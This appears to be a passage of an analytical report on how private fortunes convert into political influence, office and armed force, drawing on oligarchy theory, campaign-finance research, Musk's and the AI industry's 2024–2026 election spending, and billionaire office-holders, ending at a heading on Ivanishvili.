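# How Far Private Wealth Has Bought Political and Military Control, and Whether AI Revenue Would Change It

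## What it means to turn wealth into control

Rich people and companies have long sought political power. They have paid for lobbyists and election campaigns, stood for office, hired soldiers and, in a few cases, governed whole territories. Scholars study parts of this subject as oligarchy, plutocracy and state capture, in which private interests shape laws and appointments so thoroughly that the state acts for them. AI companies' revenue may produce unusually large fortunes. AI labour is work that AI systems do, which buyers pay for as computing power instead of wages, and it may change what a fortune can buy.

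"Control" can mean at least four things here, and people often quote evidence for one as if it proved another.

- *Influence* is the ability to change what officials decide without holding their office. When Congress passed an income tax on the richest Americans in 1894, they hired lawyers and the Supreme Court struck the law down by five votes to four, as the political scientist Jeffrey Winters recounts in The American Interest's *Oligarchy and Democracy* (2011).
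- *Office* is a legal position in the state, held by the wealthy person or by someone who answers to them. Thaksin Shinawatra, a telecommunications billionaire, was prime minister of Thailand until the army removed him in 2006.
- *Armed force* means people or machines able to compel by violence, under a known command. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who owned the Russian mercenary company Wagner, sent several thousand men towards Moscow in June 2023 and called them back within a day.
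- *Rule* is the settled power to tax, legislate and enforce over a population. The East India Company had it over much of India, but as delegated sovereignty: state powers that a government grants to a private body and can take back.

A person can stop at any of these points or skip some of them. For example, a warlord may command fighters without holding office.

### Why there is no fixed price

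The conversion rate is the amount of political or military control that a given sum of private money buys in a particular setting. Each of the four outcomes has its own rate. For example, $100 million might be enough to change a clause in a tax bill but not to win a governorship, and it might be useless for gaining command of a brigade.

Winters, whose work on oligarchs is the usual starting point, writes that "there is no precise algorithm for translating financial power into political power". He argues that someone with $1 million to spend on politics is far more powerful than someone with $100, but that $1 billion may not give a thousand times the power of $1 million. A comparison with Rome supports him, because it shows that relative wealth is a poor guide to how much control the rich have. Prospect's *Democracy's terrible secret*, a review of Winters's later book *The Blind Spot*, reports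 that the 600 richest Romans were on average 16,000 times wealthier than ordinary people in the empire. The equivalent figure for the United States in 2024 was 136,000, more than eight times as high. Yet rich Romans filled the high offices of their republic and led its legions, while no American billionaire commands an army.

Part of the explanation is the size of the state. A fortune of $10 billion would cover two years of spending for a government with an annual budget of $5 billion, but only roughly half a day for the United States federal government, which spends about $7 trillion a year.

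The fortune must also be liquid. A founder's wealth is usually in the shares of one company, and selling a large block quickly lowers the price and reduces the founder's votes in the company. In FORO's interview *Beyond Elites* (2025), Winters describes finance and money as the most versatile form of wealth. But a government can freeze money held in a bank it licenses.

How much control a billionaire's money can buy also depends on whether rivals spend against it. *Billionaires*, a critical review of Winters's book *Oligarchy* in La Vie des idées, observes that the conservative Koch brothers faced the progressive George Soros in American elections, whereas Bidzina Ivanishvili in Georgia, Christoph Blocher in Switzerland and Frank Stronach in Austria entered politics with no billionaire opposing them.

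Even within one country, the amount of control that wealth can buy changes over time. Winters told FORO that oligarchs are strongest in "the politics of the ordinary" and weakest during wars, economic collapses and mass mobilisations, when their usual means of influence stop working and leaders consider measures they would otherwise reject. He also holds that wealthy people re-arm when a state can no longer protect property. If he is right on both counts, money spent on influence buys less control in a deep crisis, and money spent on fighters may buy more.

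### Force, obedience and the modern state

The remaining condition is what else the buyer has besides money, and Max Weber's theory of the state helps explain why it matters. In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), the German sociologist defined the state by its means rather than its aims, as a community that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within its borders. Others may use force only as far as the state permits. Weber added that many kinds of institutions, beginning with the kin group, had once used force as a normal practice. In his account, modern states arose when monarchs took the means of war, administration and finance from people who had held them in their own right. A rich person who wants a private army today is trying to return the means of war to private hands, against the opposition of the state that took them away.

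Weber also asked why an administrative staff obeys, and named material reward, social honour and belief that the person or law it obeys is legitimate. Money provides material reward directly and may buy a little honour, but it cannot buy legitimacy, which in Weber's scheme comes from tradition, personal charisma or legality. Weber still called the fear of losing pay and honour the final and decisive basis of the staff's solidarity with the power-holder. But a rival can match wages, and a state with a tax base can usually keep matching them for longer than a private employer.

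The sociologist Michael Mann gives a more general reason why money alone is not enough for control. In *The Sources of Social Power*, he divides social power into ideological, economic, military and political power, each partly independent of the others. Ideological power rests on the need for meaning and shared norms. The University of Sussex's teaching notes on Mann, *Sources of power*, describe economic power as organising how people extract, transform, distribute and consume the objects of nature, and military power as mobilising violence. Political power, in Mann's usage, is a state's centralised regulation of a territory.

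Mann's distinction between authoritative and diffuse power matters most for the conversion rate. Authoritative power works through commands and conscious obedience, and Mann finds it most strongly in military and political organisations. Diffuse power spreads without anyone giving an order, as when a market price changes what thousands of people do. Economic power is more often diffuse, so a fortune can change the behaviour of many people and still leave its owner with nobody who will carry out a dangerous order. Companies are a partial exception because managers command employees, though employees can resign.

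Mann concludes that no single source of power can determine the overall structure of a society. He is writing about whole societies over centuries, so his conclusion does not rule out that someone with an exceptional fortune could buy control of a weak state.

### What oligarchs want

An oligarch is a person whose fortune is large enough to be a political resource in itself. Winters argues that the politics of such people is fundamentally about defending their wealth. For most of history they defended their property with their own weapons, castles and militias, or by jointly commanding forces that they paid for. They disarmed and submitted to the laws of the modern state in exchange for enforceable property rights. Taxation then became the main threat to their fortunes, and they fight it with lawyers, accountants and lobbyists. Winters credits American oligarchs with a near-veto over taxation,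 but says they are as divided as everybody else on abortion or immigration.

Winters sorts oligarchies by whether the oligarchs themselves can use violence and whether institutions or persons govern. Armed oligarchs who fight each other make a "warring" oligarchy, and those who govern together through common institutions make a "ruling" one. An oligarchy is "sultanistic" when one strongman protects and disciplines the other rich, as Suharto did in Indonesia, and "civil" when impersonal law protects disarmed oligarchs, as in the United States. These arrangements can break down, and he dates the end of the Roman Republic's to when men such as Julius Caesar gained private command of large parts of the legions.

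If most rich people want only protection, few of them will try to seize control, so the rarity of seizures is little evidence of how hard they are. Jan-Werner Müller (2025), in *Oligarchs are more visible than ever. That also makes them more vulnerable*, notes that oligarchs still rarely take control of the state themselves. According to Winters in In These Times' *Oligarchy in the U.S.A*, those who enter American government do so more for vanity than to rule as oligarchs, and he names Michael Bloomberg, Ross Perot and Mitt Romney. Silvio Berlusconi does not fit that description well. Müller thinks Berlusconi saw politics as his only way to avoid prison, and according to La Vie des idées, he used his companies to become prime minister of Italy and then used the office to defend and enlarge his fortune.

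The same reviewer also makes a more basic objection, that Winters assumes the motive is wealth defence without proving it. Someone who gathers wealth to stay in power behaves much like someone who seeks power to keep his wealth, and the reviewer finds this ambiguity in Winters's treatment of Suharto and of Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore. The objection is fair, and it matters in practice because secure property rights may satisfy an owner who fears losing a fortune but will do nothing for one who wants power over others.

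### Complementary assets

Business economics can describe precisely what money lacks. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, David Teece asked why inventors so often lose the profits from their inventions to others. His leading case is the British firm EMI, which developed the CAT scanner and introduced it in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training, servicing and support to use such a sophisticated machine. EMI had none of these, could not easily contract for them and was slow to see that they mattered. General Electric and Technicare already had them. EMI lost the lead within six years and had left the business within eight.

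Teece calls such things complementary assets and classifies them by how the asset and the innovation depend on each other. Generic assets serve many purposes, and a firm can buy them on ordinary terms. An asset is specialised if only one depends on the other, and cospecialised if each depends on the other. Specialised and cospecialised assets are hard to obtain by contract, because one or both sides must invest in something that becomes worthless if the relationship fails. The owner of a scarce one, called a bottleneck, can take much of the gain from the innovation, and in the extreme case all of it.

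In politics, a complementary asset is something that money must be combined with to produce control. Some of these assets, such as advertising, legal advice and rifles, are close to generic. Others, such as loyal commanders, legal authority and a working party organisation, are specialised, and their holders can bargain. Long before Teece wrote, Weber described one such holder, the American party boss, who controlled blocks of votes. Great financiers gave their election money to the boss because, unlike a paid party official, he gave no public account of it. They depended on his party machine as much as he depended on their money.

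The business remedies for dependence do not transfer well to armed force. Teece advises an innovator who depends on a critical asset to own it where possible, but nobody can own a general, and no court will enforce a contract to overthrow the government. Weber's nearest equivalent to ownership is a lord who staffs his administration with slaves, household officials and personal favourites, and equips his army from his own granaries and armouries, so that neither staff nor soldiers have power to compete with his. Teece (2018), in *Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy*, also mentions encouraging competition among suppliers when a complement is a bottleneck. A patron could likewise pay several commanders to avoid depending on any one of them, but commanders competing for the same money may refuse to fight together.

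### A chain with weak links

The rate at which wealth converts into control depends on complementary assets, as a calculation with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose someone tries to take over a government with a private force. They must raise the force (probability 0.8), the state must fail to stop it in advance (0.5), the force must obey at the decisive moment (0.3), and the country's other armed forces must stand aside (0.2). Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so the chance that the takeover succeeds is their product, 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.024.

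| Invented case | Force raised | State fails to forestall it | Force obeys | Others stand aside | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.024 |
| Unlimited money for recruitment | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.030 |
| Unlimited money, and a more alert state | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.024 |
| No extra money, but a more loyal force | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.048 |

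If unlimited money made recruitment certain, the chance of success would rise only from 2.4% to 3%, because the chances of the other three steps would still multiply to 0.03. If the larger force also alarmed the government, and this reduced the force's chance of escaping suppression from 0.5 to 0.4, the whole gain would disappear. Doubling the chance that the troops obey would double the chance of success without any more recruitment.

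Wealth does not always pass through these steps in order. A bribe to a garrison commander acts directly on the last step, and a person who wins high office may gain some authority over the state's own soldiers without having to raise any. The chain also leaves out what comes after seizure. A group that holds the palace must still get people to pay taxes and obey laws before it can be said to rule.

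### What history can and cannot show

Real probabilities would have to come from the historical record, which is a poor sample. Chroniclers record the tycoons who took over a country or failed spectacularly, but seldom those who looked into it and decided the odds were too poor. If we know of ten rich people who gained control of a state, the success rate is 50% if twenty tried and 1% if a thousand did. Using all rich people as the denominator would not solve the problem, because it would include many who never tried. *Good-for-Nothing Entrepreneurs* (Naudé, 2025) cites a Forbes count of 2,781 billionaires in 2024, most of whom have never tried to take control of a state.

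Influence has the opposite problem, because successful cases often go unseen. Winters says most oligarchs have understood the risks of high visibility, and Müller cites the sociologist Brooke Harrington's observation that some pay professionals to keep them off the Forbes list. This tempts researchers to infer influence from outcomes, which alone cannot establish how much influence oligarchs had. Winters, for example, tells FORO that the survival of offshore tax havens has no logical explanation except oligarchic power. Oligarchic pressure may well contribute, but another explanation is that governments compete for capital and find it hard to act together.

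Power can also lead to wealth. Winters separates oligarchs who go on to win office from officials who use their office to become rich, and a list of wealthy rulers mixes the two. Only the first group is evidence of what money can buy, so it matters whether a ruler's fortune was made before or after taking office.

Naudé's paper combines these problems. He finds a strong correlation between inequality, the rise of technology billionaires and the decline of democracy, and interprets this as evidence that billionaires erode democracy. But two series that trend over the same decades will correlate whatever the cause, and he also describes political power producing further wealth, so causation may run the other way too. His country table only partly fits his thesis. It lists Germany, with 132 billionaires, and Canada, with 67, as stable democracies. Naudé suggests that their older, industrial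 fortunes are less dangerous than digital ones, which is possible, but ten countries are too few to test it. The table lists Hong Kong, also with 67 billionaires, as a democratic collapse, but the decisive cause there was the national security law that Beijing imposed in 2020.

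## Buying influence with campaign money

American elections give better evidence of how much political influence money buys than comparisons between countries do. Federal law makes candidates and most political committees disclose their donors, similar contests recur every two years, and researchers can run experiments on voters and officials. Donors spend both to shape narrow rules, such as a tax clause or a permit, and to decide who governs, and a donor who does well at the first may still fail badly at the second.

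### What a donor can pay for

In the 2026 cycle, an individual could give a federal candidate only $3,500 per election. Larger sums go to super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate their advertising with a candidate. Two 2010 court decisions, *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow*, made super PACs possible.

Donations buy access to officials. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested this in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A liberal advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had given to campaigns. It told some offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and the rest only that they were constituents. Members of Congress and senior aides made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the visitors were donors.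 The experiment did not measure whether the meetings changed any votes. A very large company can get access without donating. Sitaraman (2026), in *The Oligarchy Problem in American Foreign Policy*, describes the G7 summit of June 2026, where the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind sat on either side of President Trump.

Money can also put a subject on the agenda. Lobbyists bring draft clauses to busy legislators, and in California anyone who can pay to gather enough signatures can put a proposed law before the voters. Advertising makes a candidate's name known, which matters most in primaries, where voters cannot choose by party. An incumbent in a safe seat may therefore fear a donor who threatens to fund a primary challenger more than a donor who backs the other party.

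Media ownership works more slowly. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared towns where cable companies had added Rupert Murdoch's Fox News by 2000 with similar towns where they had not. They estimated that the channel raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. The effect was small, but George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

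### Why there is so little money in politics

The economist Gordon Tullock asked in 1972 why interest groups spend so little on politics when governments hand out so much. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder returned to his question in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). Defence firms gave about $13 million to federal candidates and parties in the 2000 elections, while the government spent about $134 billion on defence procurement. If donations bought contracts, the firms should have given far more.

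"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" reviewed about 40 studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress. In roughly three out of four tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or had an effect opposite to the one expected. In the paper's own analysis, most of the apparent effect vanished once it accounted for each legislator's party, district and settled views. Donors mostly give to people who already agree with them. The paper concludes that most giving is a kind of consumption, in which people give because they enjoy taking part in politics and give more as their incomes rise.

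The study predates super PACs and relies on recorded votes, the most public part of a legislator's work. Richard Hall and Frank Wayman had examined less visible work in *Buying Time* (1990). They found that contributions were associated with greater effort by sympathetic members in committee, where legislators settle much of a law's detail.

Lobbying for a narrow rule can also return far more than the money spent on it. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz, 2009) examines a 2004 law that let multinational companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. The 93 firms in the sample that had lobbied for the law saved an average of about $220 per dollar spent on lobbying. This doesn't prove that lobbying caused the savings, since Congress might have passed the law with less lobbying and the firms with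 the most to gain lobbied hardest. Still, even if lobbying had raised the law's chances by only one percentage point, the firms' expected savings from lobbying would have been more than twice what they spent.

### Whose preferences policy follows

The best-known evidence that the rich get the policies they want comes from Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people supported a proposed change in national policy, and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people at the 50th and 90th percentiles of income and measured major interest groups' positions.

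The preferences of average citizens, affluent people and interest groups each correlated with policy when considered separately. When one statistical model included all three, the influence of average citizens fell almost to zero, while the influence of affluent people and interest groups remained large. The government adopted about 45% of the changes that four in five affluent people supported, and about 18% of those that only one in five of them supported.

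Omar Bashir's *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) used simulated data to argue that the method would underestimate real influence by the middle class, because middle-class and affluent preferences are so closely correlated that a model has trouble telling them apart. *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, looked only at questions on which majorities of the two groups disagreed. There were only 185 of these among the 1,779 questions, and the affluent got their way on 53% of them and the middle class on 47%.

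Gilens and Page would answer that agreeing often with the affluent does not give ordinary people power if they get what they want only when the affluent want it too. But each side won about half of the 185 questions on which the two groups disagreed, which is hard to reconcile with the middle having no influence. The study also provides little evidence about oligarchs, because it uses the 90th income percentile to represent the affluent, and a household at that level earned about $146,000 in 2012. Professionals with that income may hold very different opinions from billionaires.

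### The limits of persuasion

Rich candidates and parties usually spend most where a race is close, so comparing spending with votes is misleading. Steven Levitt (1994) partly avoided this problem by studying House races in which the same two candidates met more than once, which holds their personal qualities roughly constant. He found that an extra $100,000 in 1990 dollars raised a candidate's vote share by less than a third of a percentage point.

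In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments, nine of them their own, in which campaigns contacted randomly selected voters through means such as visits, calls and letters. Their best estimate was that this contact had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Early contact sometimes changed minds, but the effect faded before election day. Persuasion worked better in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters have no party label to go by.

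Few of those experiments tested television. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022) found that television advertising moves votes, and far more of them in lower-level races than in presidential ones. Both results suggest that a dollar wins more votes when voters know little about the choice.

Candidates who pay for their own campaigns generally do badly. Jennifer Steen found in *Self-Financed Candidates in Congressional Elections* (2006) that a candidate's own money was associated with fewer additional votes than money raised from other people. Fundraising builds and demonstrates support, and candidates who cannot attract donors may be weak for other reasons. Meg Whitman, a former head of eBay, spent about $144 million of her own money running for governor of California in 2010 and lost by 13 points. J. B. Pritzker spent about $171 million in Illinois in 2018 and won, but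 he was a Democrat running in a Democratic state in a good year for his party, against an unpopular incumbent who was also rich.

Michael Bloomberg's 2020 presidential campaign was the largest test of self-financing so far. He had already spent more than $250 million on three successful campaigns for mayor of New York. He entered the Democratic primary in November 2019, skipped the first four states and spent about $1 billion in a little over three months. The advertising worked at first, and by mid-February he was at around 15% in national polls. Then, in his first debate, Elizabeth Warren attacked him over confidentiality agreements with women who had complained about his company. On Super Tuesday, when 14 states voted, he won only the territory of American Samoa, and he withdrew the next day. He received about 2.5 million votes, at roughly $400 each. Bloomberg had bought recognition very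 quickly, but he also needed committed supporters and a record that Democratic voters wanted, which three months of advertising could not supply.

### Elon Musk: authority on loan

Musk backed other candidates, spending at least $288 million in 2024 to help Donald Trump and other Republicans, according to Világgazdaság's *Elon Musk ezzel végleg szakít Trumppal?* (2026). Trump won the popular vote by about 1.5 points. Nobody knows how much of that margin came from Musk's spending, and Kamala Harris lost despite her campaign raising more than $1 billion.

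Musk then gained real influence over both Congress and federal agencies. In December 2024, before he had any government position, he posted repeatedly on X, the social network he owns, against a bipartisan spending bill, and said that members who voted for it deserved to lose their seats. Republican leaders dropped the bill. From January 2025 he led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which gave him a reach inside the administration that few private citizens have had. Its staff went into federal agencies, cancelled contracts, pushed out employees and helped to dismantle USAID, the foreign aid agency.

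His legal position was much weaker. The White House told a federal court in February 2025 that Musk was a senior adviser with no formal authority to make government decisions. In this report's terms, he had extraordinary influence but hardly any office, and everything he did depended on the president's consent. In March, Trump told his cabinet that its members, not Musk, would decide whom to dismiss. Musk left at the end of May, as he neared the limit of 130 days a year for special government employees. He had once talked of cutting $2 trillion from the federal budget, but total spending rose that year.

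Groups that Elon Musk backed spent more than $21 million on a Wisconsin Supreme Court race in April 2025, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk's $445 Million Midterm Bet Backfires as Democrats Sweep Texas* (2026). Musk also campaigned in the state, but the conservative candidate he supported lost by ten points.

Musk broke with Trump in June over a tax and spending bill that Musk said would increase the deficit. The bill also ended the federal tax credit for electric car buyers, which mattered to Tesla. Musk claimed that Trump would have lost the election without him, and Trump threatened the government contracts of Musk's companies. Congress passed the bill. Musk announced a new political party and then dropped the idea. Trump had also withdrawn his nomination of Jared Isaacman, an associate of Musk's, to run NASA, but he nominated him again in November and the Senate confirmed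 him. Musk, the largest donor of 2024, could not stop a bill that hurt his own company, but he was able to repair the relationship and regain some of what he had lost in the quarrel.

Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026), based on the December filings, puts Musk's midterm donations nearly $200 million above his 2024 total. Of the 40 candidates he supported with at least $100,000, two won. He put at least $215 million behind Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, who received just under 43% of the vote and lost to James Talarico. Democrats gained nine Senate seats and at least 45 in the House.

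The Texas race shows the diminishing returns of campaign spending. *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that advertising there passed $500 million. Most voters must have seen both sides' messages many times before the last of that money arrived. Outside groups spent about $239 million for Paxton, but Talarico raised $64 million for his own campaign in the third quarter, compared with Paxton's $18 million. Broadcasters must offer candidates their lowest rates shortly before an election and can charge super PACs more, so a dollar from Musk bought less airtime than a dollar from Talarico. Talarico also campaigned against the spending, telling voters that Musk was trying to buy Texas.

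Musk's money may have had some effect despite his record of two wins in 40. He put it into races that Republicans feared losing, in a year of rising prices, war with Iran and low approval for Trump. Some of his candidates might have lost by more without him, as he said himself. But he wanted a Republican Senate majority, and narrower defeats did not help him get one.

Barrett (2026), in *Elon Musk's record $474 million election bet backfires in Texas*, calculates that $474 million was only about 0.05% of Musk's fortune. He could in principle spend that amount more than a thousand times over, so his influence is limited by how little an additional dollar achieves.

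At a conference on 18 November 2026, Musk said he felt "pretty foolish" about the spending and was "not MAGA", according to CBS News' *Elon Musk says he's "not MAGA," feels "foolish"* (2026). He had spent that week in China during Trump's visit. Trump still called him a friend, according to AP's *Musk backs away from MAGA after Republicans' midterm losses*, while Senator Ruben Gallego promised to subpoena him. Musk thus still has access to the president and still has his companies, including the Starlink satellite network, on which governments depend. He has lost his authority inside the administration and will soon lose the friendly majorities in Congress and a friendly governor in Texas.

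That governor, Greg Abbott, received $5 million from Musk and lost to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised to freeze approvals for new data centres until the legislature acts. Barrett reports that the governor's office oversaw more than $1.6 billion in tax incentives for Musk's companies. American states regularly offer such incentives to attract factories, including to owners who donate nothing, so these may not be a return on Musk's donations.

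### The AI industry's committees

AI companies and their investors had the narrower aim of shaping the rules for their own industry, and they disagreed about what those rules should be. Leading the Future, a group of super PACs, wants light federal regulation that would override state laws. Its donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter oversight. Its affiliate Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

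NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million. Both spent much less than Musk or the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake, which spent $166 million.

| Contest in 2026 | Leading the Future and allies | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | $8 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
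| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | | Graham lost |
| Florida, governor | Over $2 million for Byron Donalds | | Donalds won |
| Illinois, Democratic House primary | Over $1 million for Melissa Bean | | Bean won |
| North Carolina, Democratic House primary | | Over $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won |
| California, House | | $3 million to a committee for Scott Wiener | Wiener won |

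The New York primary in June drew the most attention. Bores, a state legislator, had written New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future set out to make an example of him. He lost to Micah Lasher by 35% to 39%, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). It is hard to attribute that result to the industry's $8 million, because Public First spent nearly twice as much on his side, and Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman, the governor and $10 million from Bloomberg. The attacks also made Bores better known. Lasher had co-sponsored the same AI bill, so the winner was also an advocate of regulation.

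Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues in ThePrint's *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026) that the industry still gained. He reasons that every politician now knows it will spend millions against an opponent, and that this fear can influence them without further spending. This is plausible, though a count of wins and losses would not show it. But the campaign also had drawbacks. After protests from OpenAI's employees, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, and the group's only named Democratic funder said he would not give again. By November, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. NDTV Profit quotes Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, who expects members of Congress to fear those voters more than the industry's money.

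In the midterms, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates won, with two races still uncalled in NDTV Profit's count. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. These rates reflect how each group chose its candidates more than what its money did. Leading the Future backed many people in safe seats who would probably have won anyway. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future put $27.38 million into primaries because it thought money mattered more there. The research on persuasion supports that judgement. The group also helped to defend a threatened Senate seat in South Carolina, a state Trump had carried by 18 points, but its candidate lost.

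A donation to a candidate who is certain to win can still buy goodwill, but the winner may not do what the donor wants. Donalds accepted Leading the Future's help in Florida and then came out for state AI regulation, which the group's funders oppose. Goodwill is most useful for blocking legislation. A federal law has to pass both houses, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a veto, so a few well-placed allies can block or weaken it. That favours the industry as long as it only wants Congress to do nothing. But overriding the states' laws would take an act of Congress, and Leading the Future would need the same 60 Senate votes for that as its opponents need for their bills.

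### California's billionaire tax

In November, California voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8% to 47.2% (CalMatters, *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax*, 2026). It would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, mostly to pay for healthcare. Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, a countermeasure that billionaires had put on the ballot. It bans future taxes on financial assets and any retroactive tax, and the legislature cannot repeal it without another popular vote.

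The tax's supporters raised $33.5 million. A committee that opposed it and promoted the ban raised more than $333 million, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback despite big wins*. Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave $102 million, which made financial sense for him because a resident with $100 billion would have owed about $5 billion, nearly fifty times as much. Supporters expected the tax to raise $100 billion, while a Stanford study cited by CBS News estimated closer to $30 billion because some billionaires had already left. Under either estimate, the opposing committee raised about 1% or less of the tax's expected revenue.

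The billionaires won with allies as well as money. Governor Gavin Newsom, the teachers' union, Planned Parenthood and the state medical association all opposed the tax, which gave voters who distrusted billionaires another reason to reject it. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the state's labour federation, said the billionaires would have been easier to beat without these allies. But Jefferson Public Radio's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026) notes that voters also rejected Proposition 41, the billionaires' other countermeasure, and made an existing tax on high incomes permanent.

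Even so, this is the strongest evidence from the 2026 elections that money can influence a rule. The margin was under six points, so a modest effect from spending could have decided the result. One side outspent the other by about ten to one, and experiments find that persuasion works in ballot measure contests like this one.

### Whether this amounts to oligarchy

In *Democracy in an Age of Powermaxxing*, the economist Paul Krugman argues that campaign money buys influence. He writes that billionaires supplied almost 20% of campaign spending in 2024 and that much of federal policy now serves them. He cites an estimate that the richest 400 Americans pay an average tax rate of 24%, compared with 30% for the whole population and 45% for people with high earnings from work. He describes a spiral in which low taxes enlarge fortunes, which then buy still lower taxes. He adds that the family of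 Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, has taken control of the broadcaster CBS.

Billionaires' share of campaign spending doesn't show how much influence they gain. In 2026 they spent more than ever, but the party that most of the largest donors favoured lost both houses of Congress. Tax rates are better evidence of influence because they are an outcome the rich want. But low taxes on investment income also have supporters who are not rich, and governments fear that capital will move away. Voters and legislatures can also interrupt the spiral of wealth and political influence. In 2026 voters in Washington state upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, Colorado's voters adopted higher rates for high earners, and the legislatures of Hawaii, Maine and Rhode Island approved new taxes on millionaires.

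Part of the disagreement is over what "oligarchy" means. Winters's "civil" oligarchy requires only that the rich can protect their fortunes under the law, and California's vote fits that definition well. In his account, American oligarchs can lose elections for years and still keep their money. If an oligarchy is instead a country whose richest people choose its government, the United States did not look like one in November 2026. Musk's losses and Bloomberg's billion dollars of spending both suggest that additional money achieves very little when voters already know the candidates.

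Neither case rules out that money could decide a close race, and a donor may be able to change the result of a presidential election decided by one or two percentage points. But the donor does not hold the power that the winner gains. Musk's authority in Washington lasted a little over four months because it belonged to Trump. Proposition 42, by contrast, will protect California's billionaires until voters repeal it, whoever is governor.

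## Tycoons who won office

Unlike a donor, a rich person who wins office can use its powers directly. Since the 1990s billionaires have led the governments of Italy, Thailand, Georgia, Lebanon, Chile, the Czech Republic and the United States. These cases are the strongest evidence that money can buy control of a state. One billionaire has dominated Georgian politics since 2012, though he has held public office for only about a year.

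### How many billionaires hold office

*Billionaire Politicians*, by Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts, traced the political careers through 2020 of 2,072 people on the 2017 Forbes list of billionaires. Of these, 242 (11.7%) had sought or held formal political office. The count excludes 37 people who served in politics before they became rich, and the Forbes list excludes rulers such as Vladimir Putin, whose wealth nobody can separate from their power.

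Billionaires tend to seek important posts, and they usually get them. Three-quarters of the 618 positions in the data were national, most often seats in a legislature. Only eight of the 242 never held any office, and six of them were Americans, including Meg Whitman. Billionaires won 80% of the direct elections they contested (158 of 198). Krcmaric and colleagues attribute this to the billionaires' money, their media companies and their freedom to choose when and where to run. Because billionaires can choose their races, the 80% is a poor measure of money's effect, as are the win rates of the AI industry's committees.

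| Country or territory | Billionaires | Sought or held office | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| China (mainland) | 319 | 116 | 36.4% |
| Hong Kong | 68 | 21 | 30.9% |
| Russia | 94 | 20 | 21.3% |
| India | 105 | 7 | 6.7% |
| United States | 569 | 21 | 3.7% |
| Germany | 118 | 4 | 3.4% |
| Japan | 33 | 0 | 0% |

Nearly half of the 242 billionaires who had sought or held office are from mainland China, where they sit almost exclusively in two national assemblies that approve what Communist Party leaders have already decided. Without them, the worldwide rate falls to 7.2%. Across the whole sample, about 29% of billionaires in autocracies had sought or held office, compared with about 5% in democracies. Krcmaric and colleagues suggest that rich people in autocracies take office to protect their fortunes and show loyalty to the ruler, while those in democracies can get what they want through donations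 and lobbying. If so, a high rate of office-holding may reflect insecure wealth rather than control by the wealthy.

The data end before Donald Trump's second administration. Good Authority notes that he chose billionaire investors as deputy defence secretary and head of NASA. Such appointees hold office, but the president can dismiss them.

Oxfam's *Resisting the Rule of the Super-Rich* (2026) used the same dataset to calculate that billionaires are over 4,000 times more likely than ordinary people to hold political office. Oxfam found that 74 of the 2,072 billionaires (3.6%) held office, including appointed and selected posts in autocracies. To estimate an ordinary person's chance, it divided the world's 51,831 parliamentary seats and senior executive posts by the 6.07 billion people aged 15 or over, which gives about 0.0009%. The rate for billionaires is 4,180 times as high.

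The arithmetic is sound, but the ratio does not show that money got anyone into office. Almost any prominent group would have a huge ratio, because the average person's chance is so close to zero. If one in a hundred members of some profession held such a post, the profession's ratio would be about 1,170, whatever its members earned. A fairer test would compare billionaires with non-billionaires of the same age, sex, education, country and ambition. The drive and contacts that help someone build a company may also help in politics, and in China the party gives seats to businesspeople it favours. The 74 billionaires held only about one in 700 of the posts Oxfam counted. Individual careers give a better idea of what the money contributed.

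### How Ivanishvili won Georgia

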